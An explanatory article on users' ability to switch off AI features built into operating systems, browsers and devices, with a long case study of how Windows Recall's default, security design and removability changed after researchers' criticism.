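# User rights to switch off AI features built into operating systems and devices

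## What embedded AI features are, and what switching one off can mean

Since early 2024, software companies have been adding generative AI (software that writes, summarises, answers questions or makes images) to products people already use, such as phones, laptops, browsers, search engines, messaging apps and televisions. Many of these additions arrive in routine updates. In December 2025, after an update to webOS, LG's television operating system, owners of LG televisions found a new home-screen tile that opened Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. They could hide the tile but not delete it, according to Tom's Hardware's *LG TV users baffled by unremovable Microsoft Copilot installation*, and one complaint on Reddit drew more than 35,000 upvotes.

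LG replied that it had added only a shortcut, "to enhance customer accessibility and convenience". It said the shortcut opened Microsoft's website in the television's browser and that the microphone worked only if the owner consented. LG promised to let owners delete the shortcut, and Keys (2026) reported in *Microsoft to end Copilot support on LG, Samsung smart TVs* that it later did so.

The Copilot tile is an embedded AI feature, meaning an AI function that a company delivers as part of a product the user already has, not as a separate product the user chose. A person who visits the ChatGPT website has decided to use a chatbot and can stop by closing the page, whereas the LG owner decided only to buy a television. The underlying model may well be the same in both cases (Copilot exists as a website, a Windows app and a set of buttons in Word), so the definition depends on how the function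 reached the user.

Two consumer guides from 1 October 2026 illustrate the range of embedded AI features. Morgan's *How to remove AI from your life*, written for the British consumer organisation Which?, covers Windows 11, Microsoft Office, Android and Apple devices, and mentions Google search and WhatsApp as places where readers will already have met AI. Which? members ask its support staff to remove Copilot from the Office apps far more often than any other feature. In *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, remarks that nearly every software or website update seems to bring new AI features. The EFF published companion guides to social media, other software and the major operating systems alongside it. Consumer Reports' *How to Turn Off AI Tools* also covers Gmail.

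*Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) presents a more systematic collection. Over four months, the three design researchers gathered 90 screenshots and descriptions of new AI elements in 53 interfaces, all in software that had previously worked without generative AI. They relied on applications that they and their contacts used, so the collection documents the practice but does not measure how common it is.

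### Where the model runs, and who could see the data

With on-device processing, the model runs on the user's hardware. With cloud processing, the device sends the request and any accompanying text or images to the company's servers. Many products do both. Apple describes how it divides the work in its September 2026 privacy notice for Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features in its phones and computers. A model on the phone prioritizes notifications. But when someone asks the Image Playground app for a picture, the phone sends the written description to Apple's servers, where a larger model makes the image.

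When a feature processes data on the device, the company can't read that data unless another part of the product passes it on. Cloud processing sends the data to someone else's machine, so the user has to rely on how that machine works and what its owner promises. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, an article on the design of the company's servers for this processing, nobody except the user can access the data, not even Apple. The privacy notice adds that the servers keep no data after they respond, though Apple may record a request's approximate size, which feature it came from and how long it took. Owners can export a log of the requests that left their device, but it doesn't show what happened to the data afterwards.

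From the outside, it can be hard to tell whether a feature processes data on the device or on a company's servers. Google's Chrome browser downloads a small model, Gemini Nano, and runs it on the user's computer. The setting that controls it used to describe models that run on the device "without sending your data to Google servers". Version 148 of the browser dropped those words in May 2026, and heise's article *Chrome* independently confirmed the change. Alexander Hanff, who writes the blog That Privacy Guy, saw three possible explanations: the promise had been false, Google was about to start sending data, or its lawyers no longer wanted to defend the sentence. The deletion is consistent with all three, so it does not by itself show that the model sends any data.

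Data can still leave the computer by other routes. Google is giving websites a programming interface to the local model, heise noted, and a site that uses it can presumably read whatever the model returns. Chrome also has AI functions that were never local. Rachit Agarwal of Digital Trends wrote that the browser sends some queries to Google's Gemini servers, while functions such as "Help me write" and scam detection use the model on the computer.

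### On by default, opt-in and opt-out

An opt-out feature is on by default and stays active unless the user acts to stop it, while an opt-in feature stays off until the user agrees to it. Chrome's local model is opt-out. Apple's collection of device analytics, which it may use to improve Apple Intelligence, is opt-in. Windows Recall, which saves snapshots of the screen, is now opt-in too.

The terms "opt-in" and "opt-out" describe only whether a feature is off or on by default. An opt-out switch may be on the first page of the settings or five menus down, and people can agree to an opt-in feature without understanding what it is. Morgan thinks this can easily happen with Recall when someone sets up a new PC. The default still matters a great deal because many people never change it.

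### Hidden, disabled, removed

Switching off an AI feature can mean hiding, disabling or removing it. If a feature is hidden, its button is gone but the function can still run. If it is disabled, the function does not run, although the software may still be on the device. If it is removed, the software is no longer on the device.

At first, owners could only hide the LG tile. Users can disable Copilot in Word. With a personal Microsoft account, they open File, Options and Copilot, untick a box and restart the program. They have to repeat this in Excel and PowerPoint, and on every other computer, because each setting covers one app on one device. A master switch, by contrast, is one setting that turns off all of a product's AI features, including future ones. Users can remove the Copilot app in Windows 11. Morgan tells them to find it in the list of installed apps and choose Uninstall, as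 with any other program.

Removal is often the most complete of these options, but deleting an AI model's file by hand does not switch off the features in Chrome. In spring 2026 some users noticed that the browser had downloaded a file of about 4 gigabytes named weights.bin, which holds the Gemini Nano model. Kerns (2026) reported in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI models* that Google warns that deleting the files by hand neither disables the features nor prevents later downloads. The "On-device AI" switch in Chrome's settings uninstalls the model and keeps it from being downloaded again. According to Google's support page, quoted in Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*, features that do not rely on the local models may still run after those models are gone.

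With a cloud feature, there may be almost nothing on the device to remove. Thurrott's *LG to Make Microsoft Copilot App on its Smart TVs Fully Removable* points out that the Copilot tile on LG's TVs just opened Copilot on the web and was not a real app. An owner who deletes the tile has removed everything LG added, but anyone using the TV can presumably still reach Copilot through the browser.

A switch can also turn off more than the user intended. According to TechRadar's *How to turn off AI in the apps you use every day*, Gmail's "Smart features" setting covers some personalisation as well as spelling and grammar suggestions. Someone who only wants to turn off the AI may therefore lose the spelling help too.

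### Refusing the feature, refusing access, refusing training

People who say they want to "opt out of AI" may not want the feature at all. They may be happy to use it but not to let it read their mail or files. Or they may accept that it reads those things and object only to the company using them to train its models. Companies usually offer separate settings for these choices, and a user may have one setting without the others.

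Opting out of AI training does not stop a company from accessing the data. According to Google's help page for Chrome administrators (the IT staff who manage the browser for a school or business), an administrator can allow a feature "without improving AI models". Google then does not use the organisation's data to improve its models, but the data may still be sent to Google so that the feature works. EFF refers its readers to a companion guide with a section that makes the same point about "don't train" settings.

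Users of Gemini, Google's assistant, can limit its access to other Google apps without switching it off. Which? directs readers to a page where they can disconnect it from Gmail, Docs and Drive one at a time. A separate tick-box on another page controls whether Google may use recordings of their voice to improve its services.

The labels on these settings can be easy to misread. TechRadar's steps for disabling Gemini on an Android phone include turning off a setting named Gemini Apps Activity, which is on by default. EFF describes it as the history Google stores of a person's interactions with Gemini. Turning it off is a privacy choice, but going by EFF's description, it concerns what Google stores and doesn't reliably show whether the assistant still answers. Switching a feature off also doesn't settle what the company may do with data it already has. On the social network X, Beignon and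 colleagues counted five steps to reach the setting that stops training on a user's personal data.

### Who holds the switch

The user often controls the off switch, but not always. On a work or school computer, IT staff may have set an administrator policy, a setting that they apply to many machines at once and that ordinary users may not have. Morgan warns that people signed in to Office with a work or school account might not see the Copilot option.

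Users whose browser is managed by an administrator can also start with a better default. In Google's table of default values for Chrome's AI features, the features are on and model improvement is off for schools and businesses that manage the browser through Google's own cloud service. Both are on for consumers and for organisations that manage Chrome with another company's tools.

Vendors can also switch a feature off themselves. In October 2026, LG TV owners saw another message about Copilot, this time announcing that Microsoft had decided to end it on all televisions, as reported in Windows Central's *Microsoft is killing Copilot on all smart TVs*. Microsoft then confirmed 1 December as the date, according to the Hungarian site PCWPlus' *A Microsoft még egy helyről eltakarítja a Copilotöt, ahol nincs keresnivalója*. LG and Microsoft made the decisions to add and remove the feature, both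 for owners who disliked the tile and for any who had come to use it.

Finally, someone else in the conversation may control the switch. Apple Intelligence can summarise messages that a device's owner has missed, and Copilot in Outlook can summarise an email thread, including text that other people wrote. When a recipient uses these features, a sender who has turned off every AI feature on their own devices is still a bystander, a person whose data an AI feature processes because someone else has it switched on.

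### Why people want features off, and why vendors turn them on

Most of the settings above address privacy, but users have other motives for switching AI features off, including inaccuracy. Beignon and colleagues cited a BBC study in which AI assistants gave inaccurate responses more than half the time. Models have improved a lot since then, but users still complain about accuracy. Schulz (2026), in *How to wipe AI from your life*, describes an iPhone owner in New Zealand whose phone updated itself overnight in November 2026 and began putting what Schulz calls "hilariously bad summaries" above her text messages.

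Others mind the interruption more than the errors. Beignon and colleagues found that Adobe Photoshop opened with a pop-up about generative AI and, when users closed it, showed a second prompt suggesting the same feature. Storage is another concern. Chrome downloads its models only if the computer has about 20 gigabytes free, which Kerns notes is a significant chunk of a 128-gigabyte laptop's storage.

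Some people worry about energy use. Hanff estimated that delivering Chrome's model to 500 million devices would cause roughly 30,000 tonnes of CO2 emissions, not counting any use of it. That total is large, but it is only about 60 grams per device, so it is a stronger argument against Google's decision than for any one person switching the feature off. Some also object on principle, either to AI itself or to the way it reached them. Andrew Lensen, a lecturer in artificial intelligence whom Schulz interviewed, thinks it unfair to force exposure on people who are morally opposed to the technology. Hanff objects more narrowly that Google told users they could opt out of an installation they had never opted in to. It is hard to say how many people hold each of these views, but Vargas (2026), in *You can stop using AI*, reported on a British survey in which people were deliberately limiting their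 use of AI while most believed that avoiding it had become difficult or impossible.

Vendors also have reasons, some of them good. One is that people cannot try a function they do not know exists, which is roughly what LG meant by accessibility and convenience. Another is return on investment. Beignon and colleagues argue that adoption helps a company justify a price rise, and that visible AI features make it look up to date. They add that technology companies have been building data centres for demand they expect but cannot yet be sure of.

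The best argument for turning a feature on by default is that some people who would benefit from it never open the settings. Google defends Chrome's local model partly by saying that it powers scam detection, which does little good if only careful users have switched it on. That argument doesn't justify a Copilot tile on a television, and it doesn't obviously justify Chrome's "Help me write" tool. But "Help me write" and scam detection share a model with a single switch, so a Chrome user who wants to remove the writing tool may have to give up the scam warnings too.

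## Windows Recall: how a screen recorder went from on to off by default

Recall saves pictures of a Windows 11 user's screen so that the user can search them later. The case for having it on by default is stronger than for most features, because it can't find anything that was on the screen before someone switched it on. Microsoft planned to enable it on every new PC that could run it, but changed the default to off eleven days before the launch.

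### From screenshot to search result

Recall first appeared in *Introducing Copilot+ PCs*, Microsoft's 20 May 2024 announcement of a new class of laptops with a chip for running AI models. The company presented it as a way to find things people remember seeing on their computer but can't locate, and compared it to having a photographic memory.

Every few seconds Recall saves a screenshot, which Microsoft calls a snapshot. A text-recognition model then extracts the text from each one, so a bank statement on the screen becomes searchable. According to Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024), Recall also records the time, the title of the window and how long each app was in use. If an app supplies a link back to the original item, Recall saves that too. It doesn't record sound or continuous video.

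Recall then converts the images and text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for things with similar meanings. Microsoft calls this collection of vectors the semantic index. Recall can compare the meaning of a plain-language query with the index and show the snapshots that match best. Someone who searches for "red barn" may find a photograph of one even if those words were never on the screen. Microsoft's *Retrace your steps with Recall* also describes a timeline that the user can scroll through to find the right moment.

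Recall does all this processing on the PC itself, which must be fairly powerful. Its AI chip must be able to perform 40 trillion operations per second. The PC also needs 16 gigabytes of memory, eight logical processors and a 256-gigabyte drive with 50 gigabytes free. If free space drops below 25 gigabytes, Recall stops saving snapshots.

Microsoft has said from the start that snapshots stay on the PC and that it can't see them. Recall works without the internet, with small exceptions. Microsoft notes on its support page that Recall occasionally fetches website icons and similar data for its timeline, and that Windows may send some diagnostic data, depending on the user's privacy settings. Neither involves sending the snapshots. Early critics of Recall worried mostly that someone other than Microsoft would get access to them.

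### What researchers found in the first version

Microsoft planned to release a preview of Recall with the first Copilot+ PCs on 18 June 2024. Before then, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont got the software running on a PC without the AI chip. He reported in *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC* that Recall saved the text from every screenshot as plain text, in an ordinary database file in the user's own folder. Several days of work took up about 90 kilobytes, so a thief with an average broadband connection could copy months of someone's activity in seconds.

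Microsoft had said that the data was encrypted. Beaumont replied that this helps if a burglar takes the laptop, but that once the owner has logged in, Windows decrypts files for the programs the owner runs. Those can include infostealers, malicious programs that copy passwords and other valuable data and send them to criminals. He tried an off-the-shelf infostealer on a machine protected by Microsoft's own Defender for Endpoint security software. Defender detected it but took more than ten minutes to act, and by then the infostealer had taken his Recall data. He also said he could open the database from another user's account on the same PC, which Microsoft had said was impossible.

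The database held almost everything shown on the screen. It left out private windows in Microsoft's Edge browser but not in Google's Chrome. On the social network Mastodon, Beaumont quoted an FAQ in which Microsoft conceded that Recall "will not hide information such as passwords or financial account numbers".

Beaumont had used unsupported hardware and unreleased software, so Microsoft might have said that the finished product would be different. Ars Technica tried the same early version on a different machine and confirmed that anyone with access to a user's PC could easily find and view the raw data, according to its article *Windows Recall Demands An Extraordinary Level Of Trust That Microsoft Hasnt Earned*, copied on Packet Storm. A second Ars Technica article, *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems*, adds that this did not require administrator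 access.

In June 2024, Alexander Hagenah, who works for the company that runs the Swiss stock exchange, released TotalRecall, a free tool that pulled the screenshots and text out of Recall's unencrypted database.

Defenders of Recall reasonably objected that a criminal who can run software on someone's PC can already do enormous damage, so it isn't obvious that Recall makes matters much worse. Beaumont replied that criminals who use infostealers work at scale. They don't browse each victim's files, and they mostly take things that are in a predictable place, such as stored passwords. Recall would also put in a predictable place a record of everything the victim had read or typed, including things they had never saved or had deleted.

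Beaumont also called it "wordsmithing" for Microsoft to describe Recall as an optional experience. Recall was on unless the user clicked through the options during setup to disable it, and businesses had to turn it off as well.

### The default changes, then the design

On 7 June 2024 Microsoft reversed its decision to turn Recall on by default. In its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), the company said that the setup screen would now ask people whether they wanted to save snapshots, and that Recall would stay off unless they turned it on. Users would have to enrol in Windows Hello, which signs people in with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN, and prove they were present before they could search. Microsoft also said that it had encrypted the search index and that Windows would decrypt snapshots only when the user signed in.

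Six days later Microsoft withdrew Recall from the launch. It planned to release the feature first to members of the Windows Insider Program, who test unfinished versions of Windows. The company said it wanted their expertise to make sure Recall met its standards for quality and security.

Microsoft changed the default under pressure from researchers, journalists and what it described as a "clear signal" in the feedback it had received. No customer had a Copilot+ PC yet, so people switching Recall off cannot have contributed to that pressure.

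Microsoft also delayed the Insider preview, first to October and then to November. In early September, people testing a preview version of Windows noticed that it listed Recall among the features they could uninstall. Kobie reports in *Microsoft is doubling down on Windows Recall* that Microsoft said the listing was a mistake. Before the end of the month, the company had made removal an official option.

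Microsoft made that announcement on 27 September 2024, when it set out the redesign. Recall now encrypts each snapshot with a separate key. The PC's security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, protects the keys and ties them to one person's Windows Hello identity, so other users of the same PC can't use them.

The software that decrypts and searches the snapshots now runs in an enclave, a part of the computer's memory that Windows isolates from everything else. Even someone with administrator rights can't look inside. When the owner signs in with Windows Hello and searches, the software decrypts what it needs and passes the results to the Recall window. Access expires after a while, and the owner then has to sign in again. Changing Recall's security settings also requires signing in.

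This addresses most of what Beaumont had found. Infostealers can no longer pick up a plain-text file, and one account on the PC can't open another's data. Microsoft said its security team had spent months attacking the new version and that it had hired an outside firm to do the same, but the post doesn't include the firm's name or findings.

Encryption does less to address Beaumont's worry about domestic abuse, where the person who wants to read the history lives in the same house. Privacy specialists had told him they were extremely concerned about this. Recall requires a face or fingerprint during setup, but afterwards it accepts a PIN as a fallback in case a sensor breaks, and a controlling partner may well know the PIN.

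Windows Insiders with Qualcomm processors got the Recall preview in late November 2024. ChannelNews' *Windows 11 Recall Finally Arrives On Intel And AMD Copilot+ PCs* reported that it reached PCs with Intel and AMD chips the following month. General release began in April 2025 with an optional Windows update. BetaNews' *Microsoft releases KB5055627 update to start the rollout of Recall* described this as the start of a "two-tier" Windows 11, because most of the interesting additions were only for Copilot+ PCs.

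People in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) waited longer for Recall. Microsoft's *Releasing Windows 11 Build 26100.4762 to the Release Preview Channel* (2025) announced its arrival there on 10 July, initially for people testing the next update.

### What the filter misses

The redesign also reversed Microsoft's position on passwords and account numbers. Recall now has a filter, on by default, that is meant to leave out snapshots containing passwords, national ID numbers or payment card numbers. The filter uses detection software from Purview, a Microsoft product that companies use to keep track of confidential data.

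Microsoft says that the filter "helps reduce" the amount of such information in Recall, but gives no figure for how much it catches. TechRadar's *Microsoft reveals AI-powered Recall feature to transform Windows 11’s searchability* links to a later story reporting in its headline that the card-details filter "doesn't work". In April 2026, Ars Technica judged that the new version of Recall is better at detecting and excluding sensitive information, including financial information, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *'TotalRecall Reloaded' Tool Finds a Side Entrance To Windows 11 Recall Database*.

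Both verdicts could be right. The first version made almost no attempt to leave anything out, so a filter that often fails would still be an improvement. Anyone who switches Recall on should probably assume that it will save some card numbers and passwords. Even with a perfect filter of this kind, Recall would still save a doctor's letter or a private conversation that contained no password or listed number.

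Users can also set Recall to ignore particular apps and websites. Website filtering works only in supported browsers, and only while the site is in the foreground or the open tab. Parts of a filtered site can still appear in a snapshot, for instance when another page embeds them or they show up in the browser's history. Recall now exempts private windows in Chrome, Firefox and Opera as well as in Edge.

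### What other programs can still take

In March 2026 Hagenah reported a new problem to Microsoft. He criticized what happens to the data after it leaves the enclave, not the encryption or the enclave itself. Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not* takes its title from his summary.

When the owner signs in and uses Recall, the results go to an ordinary Windows process for display, outside the enclave's protection. Hagenah's new tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, runs in the background without administrator rights until the owner signs in, then copies the snapshots and recognised text as they reach that process. Windows Central reported that the tool can keep collecting data long after the owner has stopped using Recall. It can also do a few things without a sign-in, including copying the most recent snapshots and deleting the whole database.

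Microsoft looked into the report and on 3 April classified the behaviour as "not a vulnerability". A spokesman said that what Hagenah had demonstrated was "consistent with intended protections and existing controls" and did not bypass a security boundary. He added that the time limit on each sign-in and a limit on repeated requests reduce what a malicious program can do.

Microsoft has a reasonable argument on the narrow point. In its 2024 post, it said that the Recall window sits outside the enclave, that the design treats this window as untrusted, and that Recall has to release whatever the user asks to see. Hagenah collected the data at the point where Microsoft had said it would leave the enclave.

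But the same post said that the sign-in and its time limit would restrict malware trying to "ride along" with a user's authentication. Hagenah describes his tool in almost the same words, saying it "silently rides along". If the tool can keep collecting data after the owner has finished, the time limit offers less protection than a reader of that post would have expected. The time limit also doesn't restrict the functions that need no sign-in.

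An attacker still has to get a program onto the PC first, and that program could then take its own screenshots. But Recall could also give it screenshots from before it was installed, perhaps months of them. That makes Recall a much greater risk for a lawyer or a journalist than for someone who uses the PC to play games.

It isn't clear whether criminals have done this. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft’s Windows Recall still raises security* (2026) says malicious hackers have already written code to copy Recall's screenshots, but it names no attack or victim and refers readers to a technical overview by Beaumont for the method.

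On 14 April 2025, shortly before the general release, the University of Pennsylvania's information security office warned that Recall posed "substantial and unacceptable security, legality, and privacy challenges" and strongly urged the university's Windows administrators to disable it. They could do so with a policy that stops Recall from saving snapshots. Unusually, Microsoft doesn't let administrators turn saving on, which only the person using the PC can do.

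### People who never agreed to Recall

When Recall reached the public, Woollacott's *Third time lucky?* quoted the security expert Alan Woodward's advice: "this is opt-in, so if you're worried don't do it". This is sound advice for the owner of a Copilot+ PC, but it doesn't help other people, such as those who send the owner messages. If the owner has Recall on and opens a message, Recall can save a picture of it, even if the sender has kept Recall off.

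Apps such as Signal let people set messages to delete themselves after a time, and both sides of a conversation may rely on that. Beaumont found that the first version of Recall kept the text of these messages after they had vanished from the app, along with emails and chats that someone had deleted by hand. The redesigned version stores these copies more securely, but the tools Microsoft lists for deleting snapshots are available only to the person using Recall, who may not remember that the copies exist. Unless that person deletes them, the copies stay until they reach the age limit the user has set, or until Recall runs out of its allotted space and discards the oldest.

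Recall automatically captures every conversation that stays on the screen for a few seconds, including those that neither person thought worth keeping. A recipient could already take a screenshot of a message or photograph the screen, but that is a deliberate act aimed at one message, and most people never bother.

Companies can be in the sender's position too. Beaumont pointed out that an employee or contractor who views customer records on a PC with Recall builds up a copy of them. If criminals stole that copy, the company with the original records might see nothing unusual on its own systems.

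A recipient can protect the people they talk to by adding the messaging app to Recall's filter list, but the sender can't do this for them or find out whether they have. Some app makers therefore made the decision for recipients by blocking Recall from capturing their apps.

Signal acted first, adding a "screen security" function to its Windows app in May 2025 and turning it on by default for everyone using Windows 11. The function relies on digital rights management (DRM), the copy protection that film and television services use to stop viewers from recording what they watch. When an app marks its window as protected, Windows withholds the contents from anything that captures the screen. Microsoft says on its support page that Recall, like other Windows tools such as the Snipping Tool for taking screenshots, doesn't store DRM-protected material.

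Signal used copy protection because Microsoft had given it no better way to keep the app's contents out of Recall. Browsers, by contrast, have an exemption for private windows and a Microsoft programming interface that lets them support website filtering. Signal's developers complained that they had to fall back on this "one weird trick".

The DRM flag blocks every program that captures the screen, not just Recall, so people can't take ordinary screenshots of their own conversations while it is on. More seriously, it may interfere with some assistive software for people with disabilities, which also needs to capture the screen. Signal's developers acknowledged this and blamed Microsoft, arguing that people shouldn't have to sacrifice accessibility for privacy. A setting that blocked only Recall would avoid the problem, but only Microsoft can build one.

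The Brave browser and the ad blocker AdGuard added their own ways of blocking Recall in July 2025. These measures only partly protect bystanders. Signal's protection works on the recipient's PC, so it depends on the recipient having a recent version and leaving the function on. It also covers only Signal messages. Recall can still capture the same message sent by email, unless the recipient has filtered out the email program.

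### The regulators' enquiries

On 22 May 2024, two days after Microsoft announced Recall, Meyer (2024) reported in *Privacy regulators quiz Microsoft over Windows’ incoming Recall AI feature* that data protection authorities were questioning the company. They included the UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

The ICO has said little publicly since then. In September 2024 it first said it had nothing to add about the coming launch. After Microsoft published the redesign, the ICO acknowledged the "series of changes" and said it would continue to assess Recall before release, as Kobie reported. The ICO does not appear to have issued any decision, fine or order against Microsoft afterwards, or to have said that it was satisfied.

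It is therefore hard to say how much the regulators contributed. Microsoft had both their questions and Beaumont's findings before it changed the default, but its fixes match Beaumont's findings much more closely. The episode also did not test whether the law would have allowed Microsoft to ship Recall switched on. European law requires data protection by default, and by the time Recall reached Europe, it was already off until the user agreed to turn it on.

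### Recall at the end of 2026

Recall is still off by default. Each person with an account on a PC has to opt in separately, either by opening Recall and completing its setup or by turning on "Save snapshots" in the privacy settings. Turning that setting off disables Recall. A user can remove Recall by deselecting it in "Turn Windows features on or off". Neither step affects Copilot or the other AI functions in Windows, which have their own settings. Microsoft still described Recall as a preview in a May 2026 version of its support page, two years after announcing it.

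There seems to be no public figure for how many people have switched Recall on. GeekWire reported in April 2026 that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run it. The share with it switched on must be lower, perhaps much lower, because some people with a suitable PC never opted in.

Microsoft itself may be disappointed with Recall. In January 2026, Windows Central's *You won* reported that the company was rethinking the feature and reducing the number of Copilot buttons in Windows. Overclock3D's *We win?* quotes the passage where journalist Zac Bowden's unnamed sources say Microsoft believes Recall "in its current implementation, has failed". The sources expected Microsoft to develop the idea further, possibly under another name.

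An app that may be the next version of Recall surfaced in October. Microsoft is testing it under the working title Project Pantheon, also known as Context Vault, and it offers the same kind of AI search over things the user has seen. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, explains that it saves only what the user selects and never records the screen automatically. It also isn't part of Windows. People have to install it from the Microsoft Store, according to TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall*, so it would not be an embedded AI feature under the definition used here. The first reactions were still mostly negative.

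## Off switches in operating systems, browsers and home devices

Recall is unusual among the AI features in Windows because Microsoft leaves it off by default and lets anyone remove it. Most built-in AI features are on by default, and the ways to turn them off vary widely, even within one product.

The table below compares the main controls in late 2026. It includes Click to Do, a Windows feature for PCs powerful enough to run Recall. When the user opens it, Click to Do takes a screenshot, analyses it on the PC and suggests actions for the text and pictures it finds.

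| Feature | Default | Degree of off | One switch or many | Downloaded models | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot app in Windows 11 | On | Removed | One for the app; Copilot in Office and Edge has its own settings | None, because Copilot runs in the cloud | The app |
| Click to Do in Windows 11 | On | Disabled | One | Stay on the PC | Suggested actions for what is on the screen |
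| AI in Notepad, Paint and Photos | On | Disabled in Notepad, and in Paint by policy; no documented switch in Photos | Many | Stay, except the image generator | Rewriting and image tools |
| Apple Intelligence | On | Disabled | One main switch, plus settings for some features | Unclear | Summaries, writing tools, image generation |
| Gemini on Android | On, on most new phones | Disabled | Many | Stay on the phone | The voice assistant, unless the owner picks another |
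| AI in Chrome | On | Local model removed; cloud features disabled separately | Several | Removed | Writing help, and possibly scam warnings |
| Copilot in Edge | On | Hidden | Several | None, but the code stays | The Copilot button and its page summaries |
| AI in Firefox | Available, though the user has to start some features | Disabled | One master switch, with exceptions | Removed | Translation, image descriptions, chatbot sidebar |
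| Alexa on Amazon Echo speakers | On | Disabled while the microphone is off | One button | No effect | All voice control |
| Copilot on LG televisions | On | Hidden at first, later removed | One tile | None | The shortcut |

Among the operating systems, Apple's comes closest to having a master switch. Since January 2025, Apple has turned Apple Intelligence on when people set up or update a compatible iPhone, and one switch in the settings turns off all its features. In early 2025, some owners reported setting resets, in which later updates turned it back on. Apple also has separate settings for summaries, so the iPhone owner in New Zealand who disliked hers could have turned them off and kept everything else.

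Gemini on Android is harder to turn off. The owner can choose another assistant or none, and can disable the Gemini app on many phones. But Android delivers the small Gemini Nano model through a separate system service that other apps also use, so disabling the assistant doesn't remove the model. In July 2025 Google also changed Gemini so it could work with a phone's calling and messaging apps even if the owner had turned off Gemini Apps Activity.

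Edge has the weakest control of the three browsers in the table. An administrator policy can hide Copilot in Edge but does not remove any code, according to Notebookcheck's *Windows 11 ships nine AI components, you can delete one*.

### Windows 11, one feature at a time

Windows 11 has no single switch that turns off all its AI features. Windows Latest's *Complete guide to Remove AI features from Windows 11* (2026) criticizes Microsoft for putting Copilot in Edge, Notepad, File Explorer, Office and the taskbar. Someone who wants none of it has to deal with each one separately.

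Some AI features in Windows are easy to switch off, even on the Home edition that comes with most consumer PCs. Owners can uninstall the Copilot app, make the Copilot key on newer keyboards open something else, and switch off Notepad's AI features in its settings.

Windows also has a "Text and image generation" page under "Privacy & security", which Notebookcheck considers the most underrated setting. It shows which apps have recently used the AI models on the PC and lets the owner block them one at a time. This is the nearest thing Windows has to a general control, but it only covers models that run on the PC, so apps can presumably still send requests to AI models in the cloud.

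Users mostly cannot remove the models themselves. Microsoft's list of updates for Copilot+ PCs names nine AI components, while its consumer support page describes four. The other five include Content Extraction, Image Search and Semantic Analysis. Notebookcheck says these three sound the most like software that reads the owner's material.

Owners can remove only one of the nine components, the image generator. Microsoft made it a separate, removable package on 28 July 2026, at first in an optional preview update. On 11 August, the option reached everyone with a suitable PC running Windows version 24H2 or 25H2. The July update also installed new versions of four other components.

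Microsoft explains that the remaining components are part of Windows. This is a reasonable description of their design, but Microsoft chose that design, and the image generator was also part of Windows until July.

### What only an administrator can turn off

Windows 11 Home and Pro are for individuals and small businesses, while Enterprise and Education are for organisations with IT staff. The editions differ in which administrator policies they accept. The owner of a Pro PC can set some of these policies on their own machine with the Group Policy Editor. Home doesn't include that program, and Microsoft's list of AI policies doesn't mention Home.

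Version 26H2, the 2026 annual update, made this gap more noticeable. It added an AI agent to the Settings app that finds and changes settings when users describe what they want in ordinary words. Microsoft has a policy that turns the agent off, but it works only on Enterprise, Education and a version of Enterprise for specialised devices. Pro users can't turn the agent off by manually creating the policy's entry in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings, according to *Microsoft prometió un Windows 11 con menos IA* (Miranda, 2026), which draws on reporting by the technology site Neowin.

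The same restriction applies to agent connectors, which let AI agents work with files, settings and other parts of the PC. For example, an agent can read, create and change the owner's files through File Explorer.

| Feature | Home | Pro | Enterprise and Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall snapshots | Settings | Settings or policy | Settings or policy |
| Click to Do | Settings | Settings or policy | Settings or policy |
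| AI image tools in Paint | No dedicated switch | Policy | Policy |
| Copilot app | Uninstall | Uninstall, or policy under certain conditions | Uninstall, or policy under certain conditions |
| AI agent in Settings | No official way | No official way | Policy |
| Agent connectors | Refuse permission | Refuse permission | Policy |

An agent needs explicit permission before it can access Home and Pro users' files, and the policy defaults to "User in control". But these users can't block connectors altogether to prevent a child or someone clicking in a hurry from giving an agent access. An IT department can block connectors, and can also force them on, which no individual owner would need to do.

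The Settings agent matters less because it is a search box that can change settings, and it runs only on the minority of PCs with the required chip. Still, it's hard to see a technical reason to deny Pro users the off switch, since it already exists and their edition accepts the policies for Recall, Click to Do and Paint. Microsoft may yet change this. Miranda notes that some of the policies are still tied to test versions of Windows.

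People also can't avoid the new features by declining 26H2. Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026) describes it as a small package that switches on selected features, many of which have already arrived in monthly updates. The same page mentions "temporary commercial controls", which had kept some new features off on organisations' PCs until the annual update, a delay that home users don't get.

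However, administrators don't always have better control than users. In April 2026 Microsoft gave them a policy for uninstalling the Copilot app, but it works only if the PC also has Microsoft 365 Copilot (the version for Office subscribers), the user didn't install the Copilot app personally, and nobody has opened it for 28 days. The last condition can be hard to meet because, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, the app starts by default when the user logs in. Some news sites still treated the policy as the off switch users had been waiting for.

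These conditions make more sense given the policy's purpose, which Microsoft's *New IT admin policy* (2026) describes as giving people "a single Microsoft Copilot app" on each device. The policy removes a duplicate app but leaves Copilot in Office and Edge, as Office Watch's *Windows 11 Can Now Uninstall Copilot* notes. Notebookcheck writes that Pro users can't use the policy, but Microsoft's own list includes Pro. People at home can uninstall the app in a few seconds without meeting any conditions.

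### One switch for a whole meeting

In Teams, Microsoft's program for video meetings, the organiser can turn off three AI functions for everybody. Copilot answers participants' questions about the discussion, Facilitator takes shared notes, and Intelligent Recap writes a summary afterwards. Microsoft began rolling out simpler controls for turning them off in July 2026 (Endicott, 2026, *Teams now lets organizers easily shut down Copilot, Facilitator, and Recap*).

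It makes sense for one person to make this choice. An AI meeting summary covers everyone who spoke, so the record would be incomplete if one participant opted out alone, and twelve participants with separate switches would rarely all agree. The organiser also usually knows whether the subject is sensitive.

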